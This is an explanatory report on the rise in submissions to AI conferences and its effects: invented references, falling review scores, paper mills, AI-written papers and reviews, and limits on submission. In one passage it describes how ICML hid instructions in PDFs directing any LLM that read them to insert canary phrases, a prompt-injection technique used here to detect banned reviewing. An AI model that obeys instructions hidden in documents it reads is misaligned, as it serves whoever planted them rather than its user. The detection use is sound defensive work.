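*GhostCite* (2026) extracted 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at four AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI and IJCAI) and four security conferences. Software flagged 2,530 references it could not match, and people spent about a month checking them. They confirmed 739 as invalid, meaning that the cited work could not be traced or that its details were seriously wrong.

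Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers a year had an invalid reference from 2020 to 2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The increase over the earlier average is 0.72 percentage points, or about 105 of the 14,607 papers from 2025. Nearly 1% of papers already had such errors before LLMs were a plausible cause. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, probably because OpenReview's "cite" button supplied it.

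The rise was much steeper at conferences on natural language processing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, including workshop papers, and found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP, the last of the three to meet in 2025, 3.7% of papers had them. These are minimum figures, because the search covered only references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue.

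*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports the highest rate for NeurIPS, estimating that about one in twenty of its 2025 papers contains at least two references that are probably invented.

| Study | Papers | What it counts | Earlier rate | 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | Four AI and four security conferences | At least one invalid reference | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% |
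| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | At least one invented reference | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS, accepted | At least one invented reference | – | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS, accepted | At least two likely invented references | – | about 5% |

The two NeurIPS estimates for 2025 are hard to reconcile, because papers with at least two invented references cannot outnumber papers with at least one. Russinovich and colleagues also count real papers cited with substantially wrong author lists, which may explain part of the difference. Automated checks can also be badly wrong. In January 2026, the information-systems researcher Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced. İlter withdrew that figure in November, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), because the software had misread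 text from PDFs, for instance by adding extra words to the end of valid identification numbers. When İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' source files instead, only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) proved to be fabricated. Estimates are therefore more trustworthy when people confirm each case.

Sakai and colleagues warn that an invented reference does not prove that AI wrote the paper, or even the reference itself. They found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar, where an author could have copied it in good faith. Such copying can explain individual cases, but it can hardly explain why the share of affected papers rose ninefold in one year.

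#### Who cites papers that do not exist

In the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) link invented references to weaker manuscripts and less experienced authors. They tried to match 111 million references from arXiv, two other preprint servers and a journal archive. The share they could not match was stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. They treated the excess over the earlier level as invented, so they did not have to judge each reference.

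By August 2025, the excess on arXiv was 0.39% of references. Among manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, the rate was 2.2%, 4.5 times the rate among those they accepted. Moderators don't systematically check references, so the rejected manuscripts presumably had other faults. Even so, an estimated 79% of the invented references were in papers that arXiv accepted.

Zhao and colleagues also found that, on arXiv, last authors whose papers had unmatched references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors of similar papers, but had caught up in yearly output by 2025. This is some of the best evidence that AI has helped inexperienced authors produce more papers without enough checking. However, the share of arXiv papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a small proportion unmatched rose by 3.6 points.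 Most of the affected papers therefore look like ordinary papers with one or two bad references rather than complete fabrications.

Papers with made-up references can also pass peer review. ACL checked the final versions of the papers it had accepted for 2026 and rejected more than 100 of them after experts confirmed that they cited work that did not exist. The chairs treated these references as a breach of ethics whether a person or an LLM had made them up.

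### The fall in ICLR's review scores

Reviewers' scores are the closest thing to a direct measure of quality, and they have fallen at ICLR. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Shan and colleagues. The 2026 figures combine Paper Copilot's average scores with ICLR's counts of accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers.

| Average score at ICLR | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6.59 | 6.44 | 6.43 | 5.39 |
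| Rejected or withdrawn | 4.90 | 4.94 | 4.53 | about 3.7 |
| All papers | 5.44 | 5.41 | 5.14 | about 4.2 |

Average scores fell in 2025, as we would expect if the added papers were weaker. Scores for accepted papers stayed level, while those for other papers fell by 0.41. ICLR received about 4,300 more papers than in 2024. If papers like those of 2024 still averaged 5.41, the added ones must have averaged about 4.7 to bring the overall average down to 5.14.

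An average of 4.7 is low, but slightly above the 4.53 average for all rejected and withdrawn papers that year. On this estimate, the added papers were typical of work that ICLR rejects, not nonsense. Their authors submitted them in autumn 2024, before coding agents spread, so inexperience is at least as likely as AI to explain the low scores. ICLR also needed many more reviewers that year, and the new ones may have scored more harshly.

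The much larger fall in 2026 is probably mostly due to a change in ICLR's scoring scale. In 2025 reviewers chose from 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. In 2026 some papers in Esau and colleagues' list averaged 0.5 or 0.67, which is impossible if the lowest score is 1, and every average in the list fits a scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. On that scale, the three scores below the acceptance threshold would each be one point lower than before. If 60% of reviews were below the threshold, the overall average would fall by 0.6 without any change in reviewers' opinions.

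After reviewers' identities leaked, ICLR reset the 2026 scores, which removed the changes reviewers had made after reading authors' replies. This probably also lowered the 2026 averages, because reviewers who change their scores usually raise them, and the averages for earlier years include those changes. The reset should affect accepted papers most, since a paper is more likely to be accepted if its reviewers raise their scores.

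Scores fell the most for accepted papers, by 1.04 points, compared with about 0.8 for the others. An influx of weak submissions could not easily cause this. It would lower the average for rejected papers, but accepted papers should have scored at least as high as before, because ICLR accepted a smaller share of submissions. The quality of submissions may still have declined somewhat in 2026. Measuring that would require rescoring a sample of papers from both years on the same scale, preferably with reviewers who did not know which year each paper came from.

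For 2026, ICLR provides better evidence that some of the added papers were weak. Its papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors were accepted at about half the usual rate.

### Paper mills

People were producing large numbers of worthless conference papers before LLMs could help them. Retraction Watch's *Plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023) described conference papers published by the IEEE, an engineering association, that contained "tortured phrases". These are odd substitutes for standard terms, such as "bosom peril" for "breast cancer" and "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". One example came from a 2021 conference, more than a year before ChatGPT. The IEEE had withdrawn 400 conference papers at once in 2022 and thousands in earlier years. It said its checks caught almost all substandard papers.

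Some authors buy their place on a paper. Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, collected more than 4,000 offers of papers for sale from over 200 social media channels. They searched IEEE conference proceedings for the advertised titles and found 1,720 of the papers in 286 proceedings. At one conference, these made up 23.5% of all papers. The papers they found listed more than 6,500 researchers from 55 countries as authors.

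The number of authors varied remarkably little between papers and was most often six. One advertisement in *BuyTheBy* (2026), a collection of 18,710 offers of authorship for sale, promises acceptance within 45 to 60 days and limits each paper to six authors, which may explain the pattern. A seller with six places to fill will produce papers whose authors have no obvious reason to work together. Consistent with this, Abalkina and colleagues found unusually varied affiliations. They also found manipulated citations.

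A matching title shows that someone put the paper up for sale, but not how the seller produced the text. LLMs may have written some of the more recent papers. But the demand comes from researchers who need publications, and sellers were meeting it long before LLMs existed. LLMs presumably make each paper cheaper to produce, so they could increase the number of such papers even though they didn't create the trade.

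These findings don't apply directly to the six main conferences. The study covers proceedings from a wide range of IEEE meetings, and a seller who promises acceptance within two months would struggle to deliver it at NeurIPS or ICLR, which reject most papers. Still, the trade shows that weak, oddly similar papers from unknown authors were not necessarily written by an AI agent.

### Strong papers made largely by AI

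More AI use does not necessarily mean lower quality, because a few cases show that AI can produce more than poor papers, though early ones were unimpressive. The team behind The AI Scientist, an automated research system, submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. The workshop accepted one, and the team then withdrew all three, as agreed, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

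The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, so someone submitting three typical papers could expect about two acceptances, and would get one or none about a fifth of the time. On that small sample, the system did no better than an ordinary author and perhaps worse. Jeff Clune, one of its creators, called the papers "okay but not great". Their faults included invented references and duplicated figures. For conferences, the more important result was how quickly and cheaply the system worked. It needed 15 hours and about $140 to produce a passable paper, while a graduate student might spend a semester on a first workshop paper.

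The company Intology says its system Zochi went further, producing a paper that passed review for the main proceedings of ACL 2025. But people checked the results before submission and dealt with the reviewers. Readers can also learn little about the average AI-generated paper from successes like this unless the company discloses how many other papers failed. The AI Scientist's team at least reported all three of its attempts.

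The best example so far is from theoretical computer science. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time is proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had been looking for such a method for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

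This paper is AI-generated if judged by its research, but neither of the main complaints about such papers applies to it. The authors checked the work, so the NeurIPS chairs' worry about unverified text doesn't apply, and people in the field cared about the problem, which rules out the COLM chairs' complaint about pointless results.

The paper also shows how quickly the evidence on quality goes out of date. It appeared only about a year and a half after The AI Scientist's mediocre workshop paper. Most of the data on invented references and review scores come from 2025, and people submitting in 2026 had much more capable tools. Those tools can help people who check the results produce better papers, but they can also make unchecked papers more convincing.

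## Whether reviewing can keep up, and what limits on submission achieve

Someone has to read a weak paper in order to reject it, so the number of papers matters to reviewers whoever wrote them. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate the load at NeurIPS 2026 by assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review:

30,709 × 3 × 2 = about 184,000 hours

That is 92 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Roughly 137,000 of those hours went to papers that NeurIPS did not accept.

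The true figure is probably higher, because a reviewer who checks a long proof could spend days on it instead of the assumed two hours, and conferences often collect more than three reviews per paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews of 23,918 main-track papers, or 3.8 per paper. At that rate NeurIPS would have needed about 233,000 hours. Neither total includes the work of area chairs, each of whom handled about 14 papers at ICML.

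### Enough people, too few experts

Whether this is too much work depends on how many people share it.

| Conference | Papers | Reviewers | Reviews per reviewer | Hours per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| NeurIPS 2026, if it had kept the same number of reviewers | 30,709 | 20,518 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| ICML 2026 | 23,918 | 17,310 | 5.2 | 10.5 |

(The NeurIPS rows assume three reviews per paper, and the ICML row uses the actual number of reviews. All three assume two hours per review.)

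Ten and a half hours is not much more than a day's work, so a single conference is manageable for most reviewers. But many people review for several conferences a year, and the work takes longer if a paper needs more than two hours.

AAAI shows that a conference can recruit faster than its submissions grow. Its 2026 meeting had over 28,000 programme committee members and area chairs, nearly three times as many as the year before, according to Biswas and colleagues. Initial submissions only doubled, so the number of papers per committee member fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. But Biswas and colleagues warn that conferences growing this fast have to recruit from an ever wider and potentially less experienced pool.

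ICML 2026 had 76,159 authors and fewer than a quarter as many reviewers. If every author had reviewed, each would have needed to write only 1.2 reviews. Organisers are therefore short of people they consider qualified to review, and ICLR describes the shortage the same way. It argues that researchers just starting their careers may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design or be able to tell whether a finding is new.

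The shortage is easiest to see at ACL Rolling Review, which reports that it received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Under the rules it has since adopted, one qualified person can support at most two papers and has to write at most ten reviews, or five per paper supported. The people supporting the other 62% of the May papers could therefore have been required to write at most about 52,700 reviews. Three reviews for each of the 17,000 papers would take 51,000, so there would have been enough only if almost every qualified person had written the maximum.

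### Whether decisions have become less reliable

If reviewing had been getting worse as the field grew, two committees judging the same papers should have agreed less often. NeurIPS ran this test in 2014 and again in 2021. Arbuzov and colleagues give the results:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to NeurIPS | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other also accepted | 50% | 49% |

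Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 25% of their choices, so the real committees agreed more often than chance but far from perfectly. They agreed even less about which papers were best. In 2021, each committee picked between 25 and 29 papers for a spotlight or a talk, and only three papers were on both lists.

Agreement barely changed while submissions rose more than fivefold, which is fairly good evidence that growth alone had not made decisions more arbitrary by 2021. But the 2014 sample was small, at 166 papers. If each committee accepted about a quarter of them, or around 40, chance could have moved the result by about 15 percentage points in either direction, enough to hide a moderate decline.

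We can infer little about 2026 from these experiments. Both took place before ChatGPT's release, and NeurIPS now receives more than three times as many papers as in 2021 and needs many more reviewers. The experiments also measured agreement between committees, which could rise even if reviewing didn't improve. Suppose a conference accepts 25% of 30,000 papers, and 10,000 of them are so poor that any committee would reject them. Two committees would each pick 7,500 papers from the same remaining 20,000. Even if they picked at random, they would agree on 37.5% of their choices, compared with 25% if they picked at random from all 30,000.

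Reviewers who consult the same LLM could also agree more often without being right more often. A repeat of the experiment would need to record which reviewers used an LLM.

### Reviews written by AI

Some reviewers appear to have dealt with the workload by having an LLM write their reviews. Pangram classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. More than half of the reviews showed at least some AI involvement, according to Emi. Only about 1% of the papers were fully AI-generated by Pangram's measure, so reviewers seem to have handed over the whole job much more often than authors did. (The company used a newer model, EditLens, on the reviews, so the comparison is rough.)

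Mistakes about fully human text can't explain the 21% figure. Emi reports a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 for EditLens, which would produce about eight wrong flags in 75,800 reviews, and the model classified no ICLR reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated. A more serious complication is that some reviewers may have read the paper, taken notes and had an LLM turn them into prose. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often mistook human reviews polished by an LLM for LLM-written ones. Some of the 21% therefore probably contain a person's own judgement.

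Emi found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and infers that reviewers had let the LLM judge the paper as well as write the review, since rewording a review should not change its score. This is plausible, but another possible explanation is that lenient or inexperienced reviewers are the most likely to use an LLM. Earlier analyses found that AI-written reviews were harsher, according to the blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. The post also describes reviews that nobody can have checked, including one that complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the LLM had failed to read the figures.

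Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared how well human and AI-generated reviews predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers that had at least one of each. If you pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the average human score is higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time and the average AI score is higher for it 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

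Part of that gap has nothing to do with AI, because most of these papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of three scores varies less than a single score. Area chairs also read the reviews before deciding, and may have ignored any that looked machine-written. The comparison therefore shows that AI scores were less closely related to the outcome, but not that they were less accurate.

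Baumann and colleagues worry mainly that AI reviews are too similar. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 ICLR papers and measured how similar the reviews of each paper were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The AI reviews averaged 0.88 and the human ones 0.81. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Rewriting a paper with an LLM, without changing the research, raised its AI review scores by 0.45 points on average.

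The AI scores also correlated only weakly with human scores, at 0.15, but human reviewers don't agree closely with each other either. At NeurIPS 2014, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. If each average combined three reviews, two single human reviews of the same paper would correlate at about 0.29. The experiment used models from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

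#### AAAI's official AI reviews

AAAI tried a more careful version of AI reviewing, in which a system examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, and then criticised and revised its own review. Biswas and colleagues report that it reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. Authors and committee members then filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, and rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful advice.

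People chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from AI, so the ratings may not represent everyone. Among committee members, 47% agreed the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the review had changed their view of the paper.

The AI reviews gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers, so they did not reduce the reviewing load. AAAI showed that AI can add a useful extra check almost for free, but it did not test whether a conference could manage with fewer people. The journal TMLR says it has been running a similar trial since July 2026, in which every submission gets one AI review that assesses only its soundness.

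### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML tested whether the rules on LLM use make any difference to decisions. Its conservative policy banned LLMs from reviewing altogether. Its permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. The authors of 16,877 papers were willing to accept either policy. ICML randomly moved 1,686 of those papers to the conservative policy and left the rest under the permissive one, and Kim, Deng and colleagues compared the results:

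| Outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the length differed noticeably. Area chairs also rated the reviews under the permissive policy slightly higher, perhaps partly because they were longer.

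Among reviewers willing to follow either policy, ICML also randomly assigned 1,008 to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. On the 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071).

The experiment does not rule out an effect of LLMs on reviewers' scores, because it compared policies and many reviewers did not follow theirs. Pangram classified only 48% of a sample of reviews from the randomised conservative group as human-written, against 35% from the permissive group. If that 13-point gap is the real difference in LLM use, using an LLM could shift a reviewer's score by as much as half a point without the experiment detecting it (0.07 ÷ 0.13 = 0.54).

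An anonymous survey of the reviewers suggests a much larger difference. Under the conservative policy, 22.5% said they had used an LLM, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. With a gap of 69 percentage points, the experiment should have detected an effect larger than about 0.1 points. The real gap is probably smaller, because the survey had only 1,486 respondents and excluded people whom ICML had caught breaking the rules. The experiment suggests that a ban on limited LLM use barely affects which papers get in, but it provides much less evidence about reviewers who let an LLM do the whole review.

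Reviewers who used LLMs also tended to say this saved them time. Kim, Deng and colleagues did not measure how long reviewing took, but if the reviewers are right, limited LLM use could reduce their workload somewhat without changing decisions.

ICML enforced its ban by hiding instructions in each PDF reviewed under the conservative policy, telling any LLM that read the file to include two particular phrases in its output. ICML drew the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance, and people checked every flagged review. This method flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, a small fraction of the LLM use that reviewers admitted to, because it caught only those who uploaded the file to an LLM and left the phrases in.

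ICML then desk-rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the rule. Kim, Deng and colleagues count 398 such reviewers, while ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* gives 506. The rejections probably deter reviewers from pasting whole papers into a chatbot, but a reviewer who retypes the main claims is unlikely to be caught.

A trial planned for NeurIPS 2026 should give a clearer answer about LLM use itself. According to NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* page, the trial will record everything reviewers type into the LLM and all its replies, and area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers produced them.

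### Caps, quotas and reviewing duties

Conferences have also tried to reduce the number of papers, or to make authors supply more of the reviewing. The rules have different targets:

| Venue | Rule | Target |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Desk rejection for extensive LLM use that authors do not disclose | Unchecked AI text |
| ICLR 2027 | At most 20 papers per author | Mass submission, and researchers who lend their names to others' papers |
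| ICLR 2027 | At most one paper per author on which nobody is qualified to review | Papers that need reviews but bring no reviewer |
| CVPR 2027 | At most 25 papers per author | Mass submission |
| TMLR | Yearly quota per author | Rapid growth in submissions |
| ACL Rolling Review, from October 2026 | A qualified reviewer or chair for each paper, or entry in a lottery | Shortage of reviewers |
| ACL Rolling Review, from October 2026 | At most 20 papers per author, and five as first author | Mass submission |

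A disclosure rule does not limit how many papers an author can submit, as long as the author discloses any use of AI. The rule is also hard to enforce, and ICLR acted only when its area chairs found concrete evidence. ICLR desk-rejected 779 valid submissions in 2026 for all reasons combined, so its disclosure rule removed at most 4% of all valid submissions. NeurIPS acted against almost a third of the submissions to its position paper track, but under a rule that banned most AI writing.

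Naming authors publicly has not kept submission numbers down either. After decisions, ICLR publishes the author names for every paper, including rejected ones, and considers this especially valuable now that AI can produce papers. This may well discourage some people from submitting, but ICLR has always done it, and its submissions have recently grown faster than those of NeurIPS, where rejected papers normally stay private.

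Caps are much simpler to enforce, because software can count each author's papers. When authors registered their abstracts, ICLR flagged those who were over a limit, so they had a few days to choose which papers to drop. After that, ICLR planned to reject excess papers at random, so a student's only submission could be rejected because a professor who co-wrote it had 24 others.

#### How many papers the ICLR limits could stop

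The 20-paper cap affects very few people. According to ICLR, fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded it in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. If ICLR had about three distinct authors for every paper, as ICML did, that is at most about 120 people. If they averaged 25 papers each, five over the cap, it would have blocked at most 600 papers, or 3% of submissions. The real number would be lower, since some of these people are on the same papers and a laboratory can take a name off. ICLR's organisers say they don't consider 20 a reasonable number of papers for anyone. They chose a generous limit because junior researchers can't always control which papers their supervisor joins, and a stricter limit at short notice could have hurt them.

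The one-paper rule would have had a slightly larger effect. In 2026 about 3,900 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and around 1,560 of them came from authors with more than one such paper. The rule would have removed 780 papers, or 4% of all submissions, if those authors had two each, and 6% if they had four each.

Authors can get around the rule by adding a qualified researcher to the paper, whether or not that person contributed. ICLR admits that this gives qualified people a reason to sell or trade "gift authorships", and says it is watching for them. The cap of 20 papers per person limits this trade but still allows a lot of it. An author on 20 papers has to review at least six papers, while those 20 need about 60 reviews.

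ACL Rolling Review has closed most of this gap by letting each qualified person support only two papers. The supporter doesn't have to be an author, but must vouch that the paper is good enough to be considered for a leading conference. A supporter who drops out must find a replacement, or ACL rejects every paper they support or co-author. Papers without a supporter enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity.

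ICLR in effect gives each newcomer one free submission. ACL Rolling Review decided against this because most authors with unsupported papers at its May deadline had submitted only one, and those papers had already overloaded its reviewers. ICLR's rule has the same serious weakness, since it limits newcomers who submit many papers but does nothing about a large number of newcomers who submit one each.

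It is too early to tell how well most of these rules work. Times Higher Education reported that submissions to arXiv kept rising in the first month of its author limit. The TMLR editor who questioned authors about their own papers chose ten submissions already headed for desk rejection, so the authors' poor answers are weak evidence about the average submission. They do suggest that the journal was desk-rejecting the right papers.

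### Simulated limits

Arbuzov and colleagues used a simulation to predict what limits on authors would do. In their model, each paper has a true quality, and each review measures it with random error. They set the size of the error from the NeurIPS experiment of 2014. If quality has a variance of 1 and the error in one review has a variance of 2.45, then two independent averages of three reviews correlate at

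1 ÷ (1 + 2.45/3) = 0.55

which is what the two committees' scores did. The model also reproduces the 50% agreement on accepted papers, which Arbuzov and colleagues had not used to set it up. They then added authors of varying ability, ran the conference for three rounds so that some of them earned an acceptance, and tried several rules:

| Rule | Papers blocked | Reviewing hours saved | Top 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by newcomers |
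|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | – | 91% | – |
| ICLR's one-paper rule | 3.6% | about 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Every paper needs an author with a past acceptance | 10% | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Each lead author submits only their best two papers | 24% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

The 3.6% is close to the 4% that ICLR's own figures suggest, so the rule probably saves little work. The newcomers in the table, who joined in the latest round, make up 29% of all authors in the model. ICLR's rule therefore affects them far more than anyone else. Only the limit of two papers saves much time, and it depends on authors judging their own work well.

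According to the model, ICLR's rule does not improve the quality of submissions, because the papers it blocks are as good as the ones it lets through. This result is less convincing, because the model assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else and that nobody submits low-effort papers. The second assumption means the model can't show how well the rule works against such papers. At ICLR 2026, however, papers without a qualified reviewer did much worse than others. Inexperience may explain some of that, but reviewers clearly judged these papers to be worse on average.

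ICLR published its reasons two months before this paper appeared, so they do not reply to it directly. Its organisers accept that the limits will hurt some people, including established researchers from other fields and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that earlier conferences reviewed badly, but argue that doing nothing would burden the great majority of authors more. They also deny that the limits are meant to exclude people by credentials, since a newcomer can still submit one paper and should get a fairer review if there are fewer papers overall. The point about fairer reviews is weak if the rule saves only 4% of the work, but it would be stronger if many more papers came from newcomers in 2027, as ICLR expected.

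### Reviewing in stages

Arbuzov and colleagues would let everyone submit and change how conferences judge the papers. Per 1,000 submissions, their proposal works like this:

1. An AI system checks each paper for clarity and basic errors, and turns back 200. A conference could leave this step out.
2. The AI system drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, and the authors correct it. One author of each submission also has to serve as a reader. Readers get ten summaries at a time and rank them from best to worst, which takes about an hour. Twenty readers see each summary, so this step takes 1,600 hours.
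3. The best 300 papers get three full reviews each, which takes 1,800 hours.

The proposed system would take 3.4 hours per submission, compared with six today. (Including the half hour authors spend correcting each summary would make it 3.8.) At the size of NeurIPS 2026, this would save about 80,000 hours. Decisions are also better in the simulation. A paper that belongs between the top 3% and the top 10% is accepted 95.5% of the time, compared with 74% under the present system. The main drawback is that authors whose papers miss the last stage receive no written review.

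These results depend on untested assumptions. Nobody has measured how well a reader can judge a machine-learning paper from a short summary, whether any author would judge papers as well as a selected reviewer, or how well an AI system would screen them. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that each of these judgements is as accurate as one full review today. They also do not account for authors who exaggerate in their summaries or readers who rank their competitors low.

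The design has a fairly large margin for error. It would still accept 86% of those strong papers if the summary rankings were three times as noisy as a full review, and it would do about as well as the present system if every human judgement were six times as noisy as assumed. So even if ICLR is right that newcomers are poor reviewers, the proposal could still work, as long as their mistakes differ enough to mostly cancel out.

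If many of the twenty people who rank a summary ask the same LLM for its opinion, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more readers won't correct them. In a version of the simulation where readers share some of their errors, the acceptance rate for the strong papers falls from 95.5% to 81.5%, still above the present 74%. But the estimate of those shared errors comes from a reinterpretation of the 2014 results, which predate LLMs, so the errors could be much larger now.

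There is some precedent for having applicants rank one another's work at ALMA, a radio observatory, where astronomers applying for telescope time rank short proposals from other applicants in sets of ten. Across more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings followed the same broad trends as those of expert panels. However, papers claim findings rather than describe plans, and a reviewer who reads only a summary may be unable to tell a false finding from a true one.

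Hiemstra suggests the more drastic change of inviting all conference speakers and leaving the papers online. This would remove the reviewing load, but also the main way for unknown researchers to get noticed.

### What has happened at ICLR 2027

The limits have not stopped ICLR from growing. The number of papers with public ratings more than doubled, to 40,458 in early November. ICLR has not said how many papers it rejected for exceeding the limits, or how many authors submitted fewer papers because of them.

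Around 60,000 papers were reportedly submitted, so nearly 20,000 seem to have dropped out before getting a rating. It seems unlikely that the limits removed all of these, because that would be about a third of submissions, roughly nine times the share in the simulation. The 60,000 may include abstracts that never became papers, and ICLR will also have rejected some papers for other reasons, while authors withdrew others. Still, the limits may have stopped more papers than the 2026 figures suggest, if the share from newcomers grew as much as ICLR expected. ICLR says it plans to share data on how the new rules worked.

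Decisions are due on 9 December. At three reviews per paper and two hours per review, reviewing the papers that remained in early November took about 243,000 hours, a third more than the estimate for NeurIPS 2026.
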